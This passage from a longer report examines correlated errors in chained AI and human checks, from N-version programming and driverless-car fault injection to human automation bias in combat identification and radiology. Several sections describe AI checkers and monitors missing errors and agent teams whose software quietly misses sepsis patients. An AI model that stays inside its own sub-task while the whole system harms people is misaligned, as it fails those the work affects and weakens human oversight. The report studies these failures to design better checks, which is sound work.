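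*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports Knight and Leveson's 1984 test of that assumption on a problem close to combat identification. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar reflections, decides whether they come from a threat and, if so, signals the launch of an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began.

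Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and some pairs of programs from different universities often failed together. Four students made the same subtle mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer's precision is limited.

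The same data also show that an imperfect second version can be valuable. When one program failed, another picked at random failed on the same case only about 2 percent of the time, although the rate would have been about 0.05 percent if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson concluded that designers should allow for shared errors, not that redundancy never works.

The students wrote short programs, and most had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had described it inaccurately. Testing a particular system can't easily settle whether its versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot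 justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

Debugging may make the remaining errors more alike. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing might find faults unique to one program more easily than shared ones. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models this trade-off, in which testing improves each version but may make the versions less diverse.

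Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even after allowing for shared developers and designs.

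A model is a particularly poor choice to check its own answers. In tests on questions about medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even when its origin was hidden. Upgrading the system being checked can also make a checker less effective, so a catch rate measured before the upgrade may be too high afterwards. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models' errors were harder to catch, because weak models tend to contradict themselves while strong ones build consistent arguments on an early mistake.

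Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give each model a claim and its opposite, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". If two models accept both claims, they share at least one error. Under one set of conditions, the method proved that at least 11 percent of the claims that both models accepted were false, when the true share was up to 37 percent. It can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Two aircraft classifiers that both answer "military" and "not civilian" would pass this test whether or not they were right.

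### Letting the classifier abstain

A classifier can also decline to answer and refer the case to a checker. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for doing this, which is to abstain whenever the most probable answer is not probable enough. For two classes, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes the rule in terms of c, the cost of abstaining as a fraction of the cost of a mistake:

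- declare "hostile" if the probability is above 1 − c
- declare "friendly" if it is below c
- otherwise abstain

With c at 0.1, the cutoffs are 90 and 10 percent. In the earlier example where "hostile" labels came from a mixture of readings, an aircraft with a strong reading had a 93 percent chance of being hostile, so the software would declare it hostile. One with a weak reading had an 11 percent chance, so the software would refer it. If wrongly declaring a friend hostile is worse than missing an enemy, the upper cutoff should be higher.

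The rule depends on accurate probabilities. If a wrong base rate leads the software to report a 99 percent chance where the correct figure is 20 percent, as in the earlier example, it will not abstain. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and recommends a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds would help if the software were regularly overconfident about "hostile" but not about "friendly".

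Chow's rule handles ambiguous cases, in which the evidence fits more than one answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases from novel ones. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines a novel case as one in a region with little or no training data. The cargo plane whose type was missing from the training images is a novel case. To refer such a plane, the software needs a separate test of whether the image resembles anything it was trained on.

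Abstention also requires a reviewer with time to examine the referred tracks. Without one, the tracks either wait or go forward under a default label, and the choice of default can matter more than the choice of cutoff.

### What a check needs in order to work

A check improves precision only if it stops a larger share of wrong outputs than of right ones. A checker who sees only the word "hostile" cannot tell a correct label from a false one. If the checker stops half of all labels, half of the correct ones will be stopped too, so the ratio in the formula is 1 and precision stays at 20 percent. This is another form of the limit set by the data-processing inequality. To do better, the checker needs evidence that the label does not contain, such as a camera image or a radio call to the pilot.

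The check should also rely on evidence that fails for different reasons than the first system's, which can matter more than the check's accuracy. Suppose an independent sensor is right only 95 percent of the time about friends and enemies alike, so its false-hostile rate is 50 times that of the first system. Using it to check "hostile" labels raises their precision from 20 to 82 percent, while the much more accurate system that copies one in ten of the first system's answers raises it to only 71 percent. The weaker sensor misses more real enemies, leaving 94 percent of them labeled "hostile" instead of 98 percent.

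A lack of time can make a good check poor. Suppose the independent second identification finishes before the deadline in nine cases out of ten. If the software goes ahead with the unfinished cases, a tenth of the false labels get through unexamined and precision falls from 99.6 to 71 percent, as it would if the checker had copied one answer in ten. If the software holds them instead, precision stays at 99.6 percent, but the chance of losing the hostile aircraft rises from 2 to 12 percent.

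Finally, the checker needs the power to stop the action and correct the record. An objection does not reduce errors if a commander or the next program ignores it. If the checker can refuse a proposal but not correct the track behind it, the same mistake may come back at the next update. If a mistake comes back ten times, and the check has an independent 90 percent chance of catching it each time, there is a 65 percent chance that it gets through at least once. Experiments can measure how well people meet these conditions in practice.

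### When there is no time for a person

Some systems have a safe state to fall back on. Knight and Leveson describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two programs run side by side and the system disconnects if their outputs differ too much, since the crew can land safely without it. On a Swedish railway, a disagreement between two programs turns the signals red. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that critical functions had no safe state available and no higher authority that could cope with a failure. Whether a warship has a safe state depends on what is approaching. Holding fire is safe for the cargo plane but may be fatal for the ship if the track is a missile.

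The case for full automation is strongest here. Suppose a missile flying at 900 metres per second appears 27 kilometres from a ship, which gives the ship 30 seconds before it arrives. If tracking takes 5 seconds and the interceptor needs 15, the operator has 10 seconds to decide whether to fire. An operator who needs 20 seconds to judge a track will be too late, and eight missiles arriving together would need 160 seconds of attention. Waiting for approval would leave the ship undefended, but letting the system fire when approval is late would make the operator irrelevant.

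The base rate during such an attack also strengthens the case for automation. If there are ten missiles and ten friendly aircraft in the area, the original identification stage will label 9.9 missiles and 0.01 friends hostile on average, for a precision of 99.9 percent without any check. The same software in the same mode has a precision of 20 percent once the attack is over and friends again outnumber enemies 4,000 to one. People may therefore do more good by deciding when and where to use the automatic mode than by judging each track. They can plan much of this in advance, but they need evidence of the attack from outside the track picture, because a group of false tracks can look like a raid.

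A ship defending itself against missiles has no time for slow checks, but a second sensor with its own classifier might confirm a missile's identity in under a second. A designer who removes the operator can therefore still require two independent identifications. This requirement means the system will miss some additional missiles, and in a large raid even 1 percent more may be too many. A planned strike on a building, by contrast, usually allows minutes or hours for someone to look for fresh evidence.

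## Tests of AI systems that feed one another

To measure how an upstream error changes a downstream output, testers have to change one stage's output and keep the next stage the same. Engineers call this fault injection when they introduce the error deliberately. Much of this work concerns driverless cars, where perception software passes a list of objects to a planner, which chooses the car's path and speed without human approval.

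### Planting faults in a simulated car

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations in which a car had to cross a one-way street where five other cars had right of way. Its control software looked for a gap in the traffic and adjusted the car's speed to fit. In 9,661 runs, a program planted faults in the list of objects before the list reached the control software. Another 8,695 runs had ordinary sensor noise but no planted faults.

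Collisions rose from a little over 1 percent of runs to about 4 percent, and the average closest distance to another car fell from 8.6 to 7.0 metres. The type of fault made a large difference.

| Planted fault | Odds of a collision, relative to no planted fault |
|---|---|
| Missed car | 5.2 |
| Blind region | 4.9 |
| Positions rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.5 |
| Phantom car | 2.2 |
| Delay of 0.3 or 0.6 seconds | 1.8 |
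| Distances wrong by up to 100 percent | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

A missed car can make an occupied stretch of road look like a gap. Phantom cars more than doubled the odds of a collision, though they might be expected only to make the car more cautious. The car has to time its arrival between other vehicles, so a phantom can push it out of a safe gap and into a worse one. The distance error probably did less harm because it was proportional to each car's distance from the intersection, so it shrank to zero as the car arrived.

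These figures understate the harm a fault does when it occurs. In half of the test conditions, the program chose at random once per run whether to insert a fault, with a probability between 1 and 50 percent, so fewer than one in five of those runs contained one. In the other half, it chose again every 14.5 milliseconds, so faults switched on and off during a run.

The input was only partly realistic because the object list came from the simulator's own record of where everything was. The control software was deliberately simple, and every run used the same intersection. None of the faults changed an object's label, which is the kind of error that occurred before the Tempe crash. The study is good evidence that perception errors affect the driving, but the odds it found may not apply to other roads or planners.

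*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) introduced errors earlier in the chain, as camera and lidar (laser-ranging) faults in Apollo, an industrial driving system that fuses the two sensors. A search program found fault settings that led to safety violations despite the fusion, and experiments with physical vehicles supported the findings. Because the program was searching for failures, its results don't measure how often they would occur in normal driving.

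### Why detection scores predict driving poorly

Developers usually judge perception software by a detection score, which rises as the software finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), for example, compares the centre of each detected vehicle with its true position and averages the results for tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Such a score gives a missed car in a side street the same weight as a missed car straight ahead.

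*PEM* (2023), which models perception errors for virtual testing, argues that an error is critical only if it leads to unsafe behaviour. It adds that no detection metric generalises easily to every planner, because perception requirements vary with driving style.

*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) used the output of real detectors to test how perception affects planning. Switching between two detection modes changed the safety score of one published planner, PDM-Closed, in only 45 of 1,440 traffic situations. Removing detections that matched no recorded object reduced that number to 6, so most of the changes depended on apparent false detections. A test that counted only missed objects would have ignored those detections.

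Simulated errors exaggerated the difference between the two modes. An error profile based on 46,469 object outcomes from another dataset predicted a gap of 34 percentage points in the share of real objects they found, but the measured gap was 12 points. Fault-injection studies that use invented error rates could exaggerate in the same way. *EMPERROR* (2024) tries to avoid this by training a model to imitate a particular detector's mistakes, including duplicate detections that earlier error models could not capture.

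The choice of planner matters too. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) connected the perception software from UniAD, a driving system that learns both perception and planning, to sixteen textbook planners in a simulator. Nine of them drove better than UniAD's own planner, so driving quality could vary across the seventeen planners despite the same detection score.

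Some errors also disappear as the car keeps driving. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) distinguishes open-loop tests, which compare the software's output with a recording, from closed-loop tests, in which the car acts on the output and then responds to the result. In a closed-loop test, the planner can make up for an error by planning again. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* used open-loop tests, so errors could not fade or build up.

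Whether a planner recovers from errors depends partly on whether they persist. In *Shift & Drift* (2026), planners could partly correct for noise that was independent at each step, but persistent noise built up into a drift, and planners trained to imitate expert drivers could not recover from it. A planner trained by trial and error did much better. The noise affected the cars' movements rather than their perception, but a misaligned sensor would probably cause similar trouble, since its errors also persist.

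One alternative is to score perception by its effect on the car's plan. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced such a score. People who judged different sets of detections for the same scene agreed with it significantly more often than with standard scores. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics* instead estimates how much effort the car would need to avoid a collision after each error, which doesn't require a complete planner.

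*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight driving planners. The overall open-loop score predicted closed-loop driving well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation for its collision component was only 0.45. Both figures are imprecise because they come from only eight planners.

Closed-loop tests can also attribute collisions to the wrong car. In some simulators, the other cars replay recorded movements and can't react to the test car. *AETHER* (2026) examined 200 collisions with other vehicles in such a simulator, none of them the test car's fault, and found that 98 percent were rear-end collisions. When the other cars could react, collisions that weren't the test car's fault became less common for every planner, while the rate of at-fault collisions showed no clear change. A fault-injection study that counts every collision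 may therefore include some that the simulator caused.

### Tests that start from a correct picture

Many planner tests leave out perception errors. As *Old-School Planners* points out, rule-based planners had already beaten learned ones on a benchmark called nuPlan, but there they received the true position of every object and a detailed map, so those results measure only planning.

The US Air Force's DASH experiments test AI-generated courses of action, which are proposed plans for responding to a military situation. If the software receives a scenario with the correct positions and identities, the experiment can test whether it plans quickly and well, but not how errors compound, because there are no upstream errors for the software to pass on, magnify or correct.

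In a test that gives the planner the true picture, a planner that made no mistakes of its own would get a perfect score, even if wrong labels would lead it to attack friendly forces in practice. To measure the effect of wrong labels, organisers would have to run each scenario twice, once with the true picture and once with what real sensors and trackers reported, and compare the plans.

### When the model misreads the image

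A single AI model can now both read an image and reason about it, which makes it harder to tell whether an error came from the reading or the reasoning. In an example from *Do You See Me* (2025), a model asked to count the black dots in certain boxes counted seven when there were four. The same misreading made its answer to a second question wrong, although its reasoning on that question was sound.

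*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. Visual perception errors accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 percent of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 percent). An AI model classified the errors, and a second model's classification gave 72 percent for perception errors. In the *StateSight* benchmark (2026), misreading the image was also the largest category of error, ahead of faulty reasoning.

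The 73 percent figure depends on the choice of questions. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, and 58 percent of the final set included an image.

Extra reasoning did little to fix these errors. The researchers grouped the questions into sets of four similar versions and counted a set as solved only if a model got every version right on each of four tries. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning effort, its score rose from 55 to 98 percent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67 to 70 percent on vision tasks. The model still had the image, so it could in principle have corrected itself by looking again.

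The models' errors also clustered. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8 percent of single tries. By the product rule, it would get all 16 tries in a set right about 70 percent of the time. It did so 92.4 percent of the time, because it failed repeatedly on the same few questions. Repeating those questions would not help much. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time.

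### When a model reads its own mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that errors can make later errors more likely. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet by turn 15, even the best model in the test, Qwen3-32B, had fewer than half of its runs still free of mistakes. A constant error rate of 1 percent per turn would have left 86 percent of runs free of mistakes.

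The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. They checked only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so an inherited mistake did not count against it. Very large models were almost perfect after an error-free history. Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, and making the models larger did not solve the problem. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, so a text full of mistakes leads to more mistakes.

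Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning did not refer to those answers. For models without this training, deleting the history helped, but telling them to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. Leading models now commonly reason this way, so the effect probably matters less than it did in 2025.

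The task was artificial, although Sinha and colleagues also found the effect in more realistic tests such as online shopping. Errors were also unusually easy to recover from, because the dictionary and all the earlier words remained available, so a model could ignore a wrong total and start again from the original data. A model given a wrong "hostile" label without the sensor data can't do this, because it would have nothing left to work from.

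Errors can also pass between models. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tested this in teams of agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps. It planted one false statement in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents adopted it. In teams arranged as a chain, the error spread from one agent to the next. Models usually give their instructions a lot of weight, so an ordinary mistake in another agent's message might spread less easily.

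### Coordinators and feedback loops

A coordinating agent might stop errors from compounding. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In another, a coordinator divided up the work and checked the results.

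The study reports that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents did not communicate and 4.4-fold when they had a coordinator. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not error rates. Teams failed at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents did.

| Arrangement | Average share of tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% |
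| Team without communication | 37.0% |
| Team with a coordinator | 46.3% |

On average, then, the coordinator only brought the team back to the level of one agent working alone, but results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, which agents could split into separate parts, a coordinated team scored 81 percent higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, the coordinated team scored 50 percent lower than a single agent, and the team without communication scored 70 percent lower.

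The planning task is more like a chain from sensor to recommendation, and its results give little reason to expect that adding a coordinator will make such a chain safer. But the tests did not deliberately introduce upstream errors, and the agents in the first kind of team worked in parallel. The study therefore measures team performance and gives only indirect evidence about how a mistake moves from one stage to the next.

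*Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* (2026) simulates five AI tools handling a real sequence of primary care tasks: scheduling, documentation, coding (recording treatments as standard billing codes), billing and referrals. The simulation used 1,000 artificial patients and 100 runs, with error rates partly based on published evidence. It divided the total error by what simple addition would predict, so a ratio of 1 means that errors just add up.

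| Simulated tools | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Documentation and coding | 0.50 |
| All five | 1.01 |
| All five, with referrals feeding back into scheduling | 2.25 |

The errors partly cancelled out with two tools, added up with five, and more than doubled with a feedback loop. A loop can do this because it sends the same error through the chain again, which adds new errors. A targeting system would have a similar loop if its recommendations determined where the sensors were pointed next.

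The simulation included no actual AI tools, and its result depends on how the researchers modelled the connections. The reported range for the last ratio, 2.03 to 2.49, accounts for random variation between runs but not for possible errors in the model itself. The simulation supports testing loops separately more strongly than it supports the claim that they double errors in real clinics.

### AI systems as checkers

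*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes teams of AI agents that had many chances to check one another's work and often missed them. In one task, Claude models wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents. The agents could not meet both of their goals, which were to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and to keep average costs below $1,000 per patient.

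With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the sepsis detection rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's software. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. Agents in teams tended to stay within their own part of the job. Averaged across the models, only 27 percent of team runs included an agent that noticed the finished software was missing sick patients.

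Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system and, in another version, told every programmer that they were personally responsible for it. None of these changes consistently closed the gap.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one agent became safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to roughly the single agent's level of safety. The lead could see and correct the finished software, which a reviewer of one part often cannot do.

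Eighty-four percent of the gap between teams and single agents was accounted for by whether any agent tested the whole system, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so this doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviours accounted for only 16 percent of the gap, and the result was not statistically significant.

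The sepsis score also counts only missed cases, so software that treated every patient, healthy or not, would get a perfect safety score. The written requirements seem to have worked mainly by making the agents more cautious, so some of the improvement came from accepting more false alarms. In a system where nearly everyone is healthy, or nearly every aircraft is friendly, the harm from those false alarms could outweigh the benefit of missing fewer cases.

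More capable models may not be more independent checkers. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that teams of large models reached almost complete agreement and corrected very few errors, while smaller models stayed more independent. It suggests that larger models give more persuasive reasons, which makes other agents more likely to defer.

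Models can also make the same mistake without communicating. In one set of spatial questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models got that version wrong on 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 errors on the other three versions combined. A second model from another company would often have approved the first model's wrong answer.

Errors in a system's perception can also weaken a checker that relies on that perception. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested a monitor that predicts collisions partly from the planner's own perception. The monitor was less likely to warn of a collision when the planner had missed an object, at least when the limit on false alarms was strict, but it still caught some of these collisions.

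People seem to make different mistakes from models. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each of 315 candidate questions. The people were most accurate on vision and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following tasks, while the models showed the opposite pattern on the questions that reached the final set. People's accuracy on those questions was 91 percent, even without time pressure. But a person who checks a model's reading of an image is probably less likely than another model to repeat the first model's mistake.

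## Experiments with people as the check

People may make different mistakes from software, but this helps only if they form their own judgement before accepting the answer on the screen. Researchers test whether people do this by giving them advice already known to be right or wrong. Over-reliance, also called misuse or automation bias, means accepting wrong advice, which lowers the catch rate of a human check. Under-reliance, also called disuse or algorithm aversion, means rejecting correct advice, which raises the false-stop rate.

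### Looking for camouflaged soldiers

In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet, 2001), 91 college students looked at 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, and decided whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. They worked either unaided or with an automated aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. Over-reliance on the aid was more common than under-reliance at all three accuracy levels, with overall probabilities of 0.27 and 0.13.

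Suppose these figures are the chances that a student answered wrongly when the aid was wrong and when it was right, and that they were the same for all three aids. A student with the 60 percent aid would then be right 81 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.87 + 0.4 × 0.73), much more often than the aid alone. A student with the 90 percent aid would be right 86 percent of the time, less often than the aid alone. The same reviewer can therefore raise accuracy when the aid is poor and lower it when the aid is good. The break-even point is an aid that is right about 85 percent of the time, though this figure is rough because the real chances probably varied with the aid.

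### An aid that answers "friend" or "unknown"

Identification aids for infantry work like IFF. A device on the rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If no answer comes back, the aid reports "unknown", which does not prove that the target is an enemy.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied how people use such an aid in a simulated combat task. Its "friend" answers were always correct, so participants only had to decide how to treat "unknown". The experimenters told half of the participants how often an "unknown" was really an enemy. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of the Canadian research project behind the experiment, reports that participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability. They relied on the aid more if they trusted it, but their trust did not closely follow its real accuracy. Telling participants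 the true figure made their trust and reliance more appropriate.

The researchers judged reliance by comparing each participant's willingness to shoot with the best level, given the share of enemies and the rewards for right and wrong decisions. This is a better measure than agreement with the aid, because someone who shoots at every "unknown" may be relying on the aid too much or about the right amount, depending on how many of those targets are enemies.

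That number also changes from place to place. Suppose three quarters of friendly soldiers answer the query and no enemies do. If half of the people in the area are enemies, 80 percent of the people labeled "unknown" will be enemies. If one in ten is an enemy, the figure falls to 31 percent, although the device works as before. Telling soldiers the 80 percent figure from a training exercise could therefore make them more dangerous to their own side.

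Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) tested displays that showed the aid's reliability as a pie chart or a random mesh, either combined with the identification or in a separate place. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when reliability and identification were combined, and the mesh helped them tell friends from enemies. A reliability figure may therefore help more when it is built into the aircraft's symbol than when it is shown in a corner of the screen.

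How well people work with a detector also depends on which accuracy figures they see. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, had 60 participants steer a simulated swarm of drones while looking for people in the drones' photographs, with help from an imperfect automated detector. Participants who knew the detector's predictive values (how often an alarm, or the absence of one, was right) or its overall success rate did better than those who knew its detection rate and the share of empty scenes it correctly left unflagged. To judge from the last two figures whether the detector is right, a person has to combine them with how often scenes contain someone, which few people can do in their heads.

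Displaying uncertainty does not always help. Du and colleagues also describe an experiment by Fletcher and others (2017) with simulated sonar, in which rings on the screen showed how likely each return was to be a target. The rings did not seem to improve people's overall ability to tell targets from noise.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They gave an answer, received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right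 and whether to describe its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

The tendency to over-rely on the advice varied with people's experience of AI in a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. It did not simply fall as experience rose.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. When the AI's advice was wrong on the easier images, the cadets followed it in 8.3 percent of their answers and the public in 18.2 percent. These figures allow for differences in age, sex, knowledge of AI, trust in AI and accuracy in practice.

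Military education may explain the gap, but the experiment can't establish that. The cadets chose their career, fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, and they took it in 2025, three years after the public did. They were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77 percent of aircraft in practice rounds. The public identified 52 percent, barely better than guessing, so they had little reason to prefer their own answers to the software's.

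Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which probably overstates under-reliance. They counted 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for the cadets, almost exactly the number of easier trials in which people received any AI advice. The 45 percent therefore seems to include people who were already right and whose answer the advice confirmed. For the same reason, the 8.3 and 18.2 percent figures probably understate how often wrong advice leads people to abandon a correct answer.

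Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the person or algorithm advising them was described as well tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration. In the real world it might be, but in the experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, which is worrying because a supplier's exaggerated claim could mislead them too.

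Relying too little on automation can also be fatal. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output.

### Wrong advice to experts

Experience gives only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

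| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with right advice | Rated correctly with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions did not come from a real AI system, no patient depended on the answers, and the error rate was far higher than in normal use. Sánchez therefore treats the results as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, not as an estimate of the damage in a clinic. Rarer errors might make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more such mistakes with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

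The absence of advice can also mislead people. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, they found a median of 71 percent when working alone and 39 percent when using the AI. The sample was small and deliberately included many AI errors. The readers seem to have treated the absence of a prompt as evidence that nothing was there, which made their errors more like the AI's.

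The same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. A second officer who can see the first officer's identification is therefore not an independent check either.

One possible remedy is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the software's. In the aircraft experiment people did this, and most kept their answers when the advice was wrong. The radiologists who saw suggestions while reading were much more easily misled. The tasks differed too much for this comparison to prove that the order was the cause. Still, hiding the label at first takes little effort and should make the two judgements more independent.

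General training in AI may not be enough. In a trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, those who received advice containing deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm. What people learn also matters, because training can teach operators to trust a system, as it did with Patriot crews.

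### What happens when errors are rare

In most of these experiments wrong advice was common, but a reviewer in a working system may see an error only once in a thousand outputs. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in 100 did. This is called the low-prevalence effect. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target.

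Part of this behaviour is a reasonable response to the odds. Suppose a reviewer gets an impression of how suspicious each output looks. Impressions vary, but for wrong outputs they are on average d standard deviations higher than for correct ones. If a share p of the outputs is wrong, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should stop an output when the impression exceeds

d/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p] / d

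measured in standard deviations above the average for correct outputs. With d equal to 3, this gives the following results.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors caught | Correct outputs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 93% | 6.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 78% | 1.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 21% | 0.007% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling right from wrong in every row, but misses almost four out of five errors when one output in 1,000 is wrong. Volunteers in the baggage experiment did not adjust this far, since they still found 70 percent of the tools when only one bag in 100 contained one.

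The strict threshold makes sense only if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. If letting an error through is about 1,000 times worse than stopping a correct output, the reviewer should keep the threshold from the first row and catch 93 percent of errors. In every 1,000 outputs, they will then stop about 67 correct ones and at most one wrong one. A commander probably would not tolerate that for long, and a reviewer probably would not keep raising objections that are almost always mistaken.

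Even if reviewers still catch 70 percent of errors when one output in 1,000 is wrong, as they did at one in 100, they miss more than four times as many errors as a test with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs would suggest. At one minute per output, a reviewer sees an error about every 17 hours of work and catches one about every 24 hours, so they get very little practice at recognising errors.

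The earlier example with 4,000 friendly aircraft and one hostile one has this error rate. The identification stage mislabels about four of the 4,001 aircraft, so someone who checks every label sees about one error in 1,000. Someone who checks only the "hostile" labels sees about five, of which four are wrong. For that person, the rare item is the real enemy, and they may be too ready to dismiss it as another false alarm.

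Expectations can also make people more likely to judge others hostile. In an experiment Bryant describes, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whom to engage. When the instructions mentioned a general threat, the reservists reported more hostile contacts and wrongly identified contacts as hostile marginally more often, but they did not become significantly better at recognising real enemies.

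### Moving the second reader in Swedish breast screening

Breast screening is a good place to study how people check for something rare. In Germany, radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most of them without any sign of cancer (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could identify the mammograms for which a second reader was most useful.

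*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two readers assessed the 7.2 percent of examinations that scored 10, and one reader assessed nearly all the rest. The few that the software failed to score went through standard double reading.

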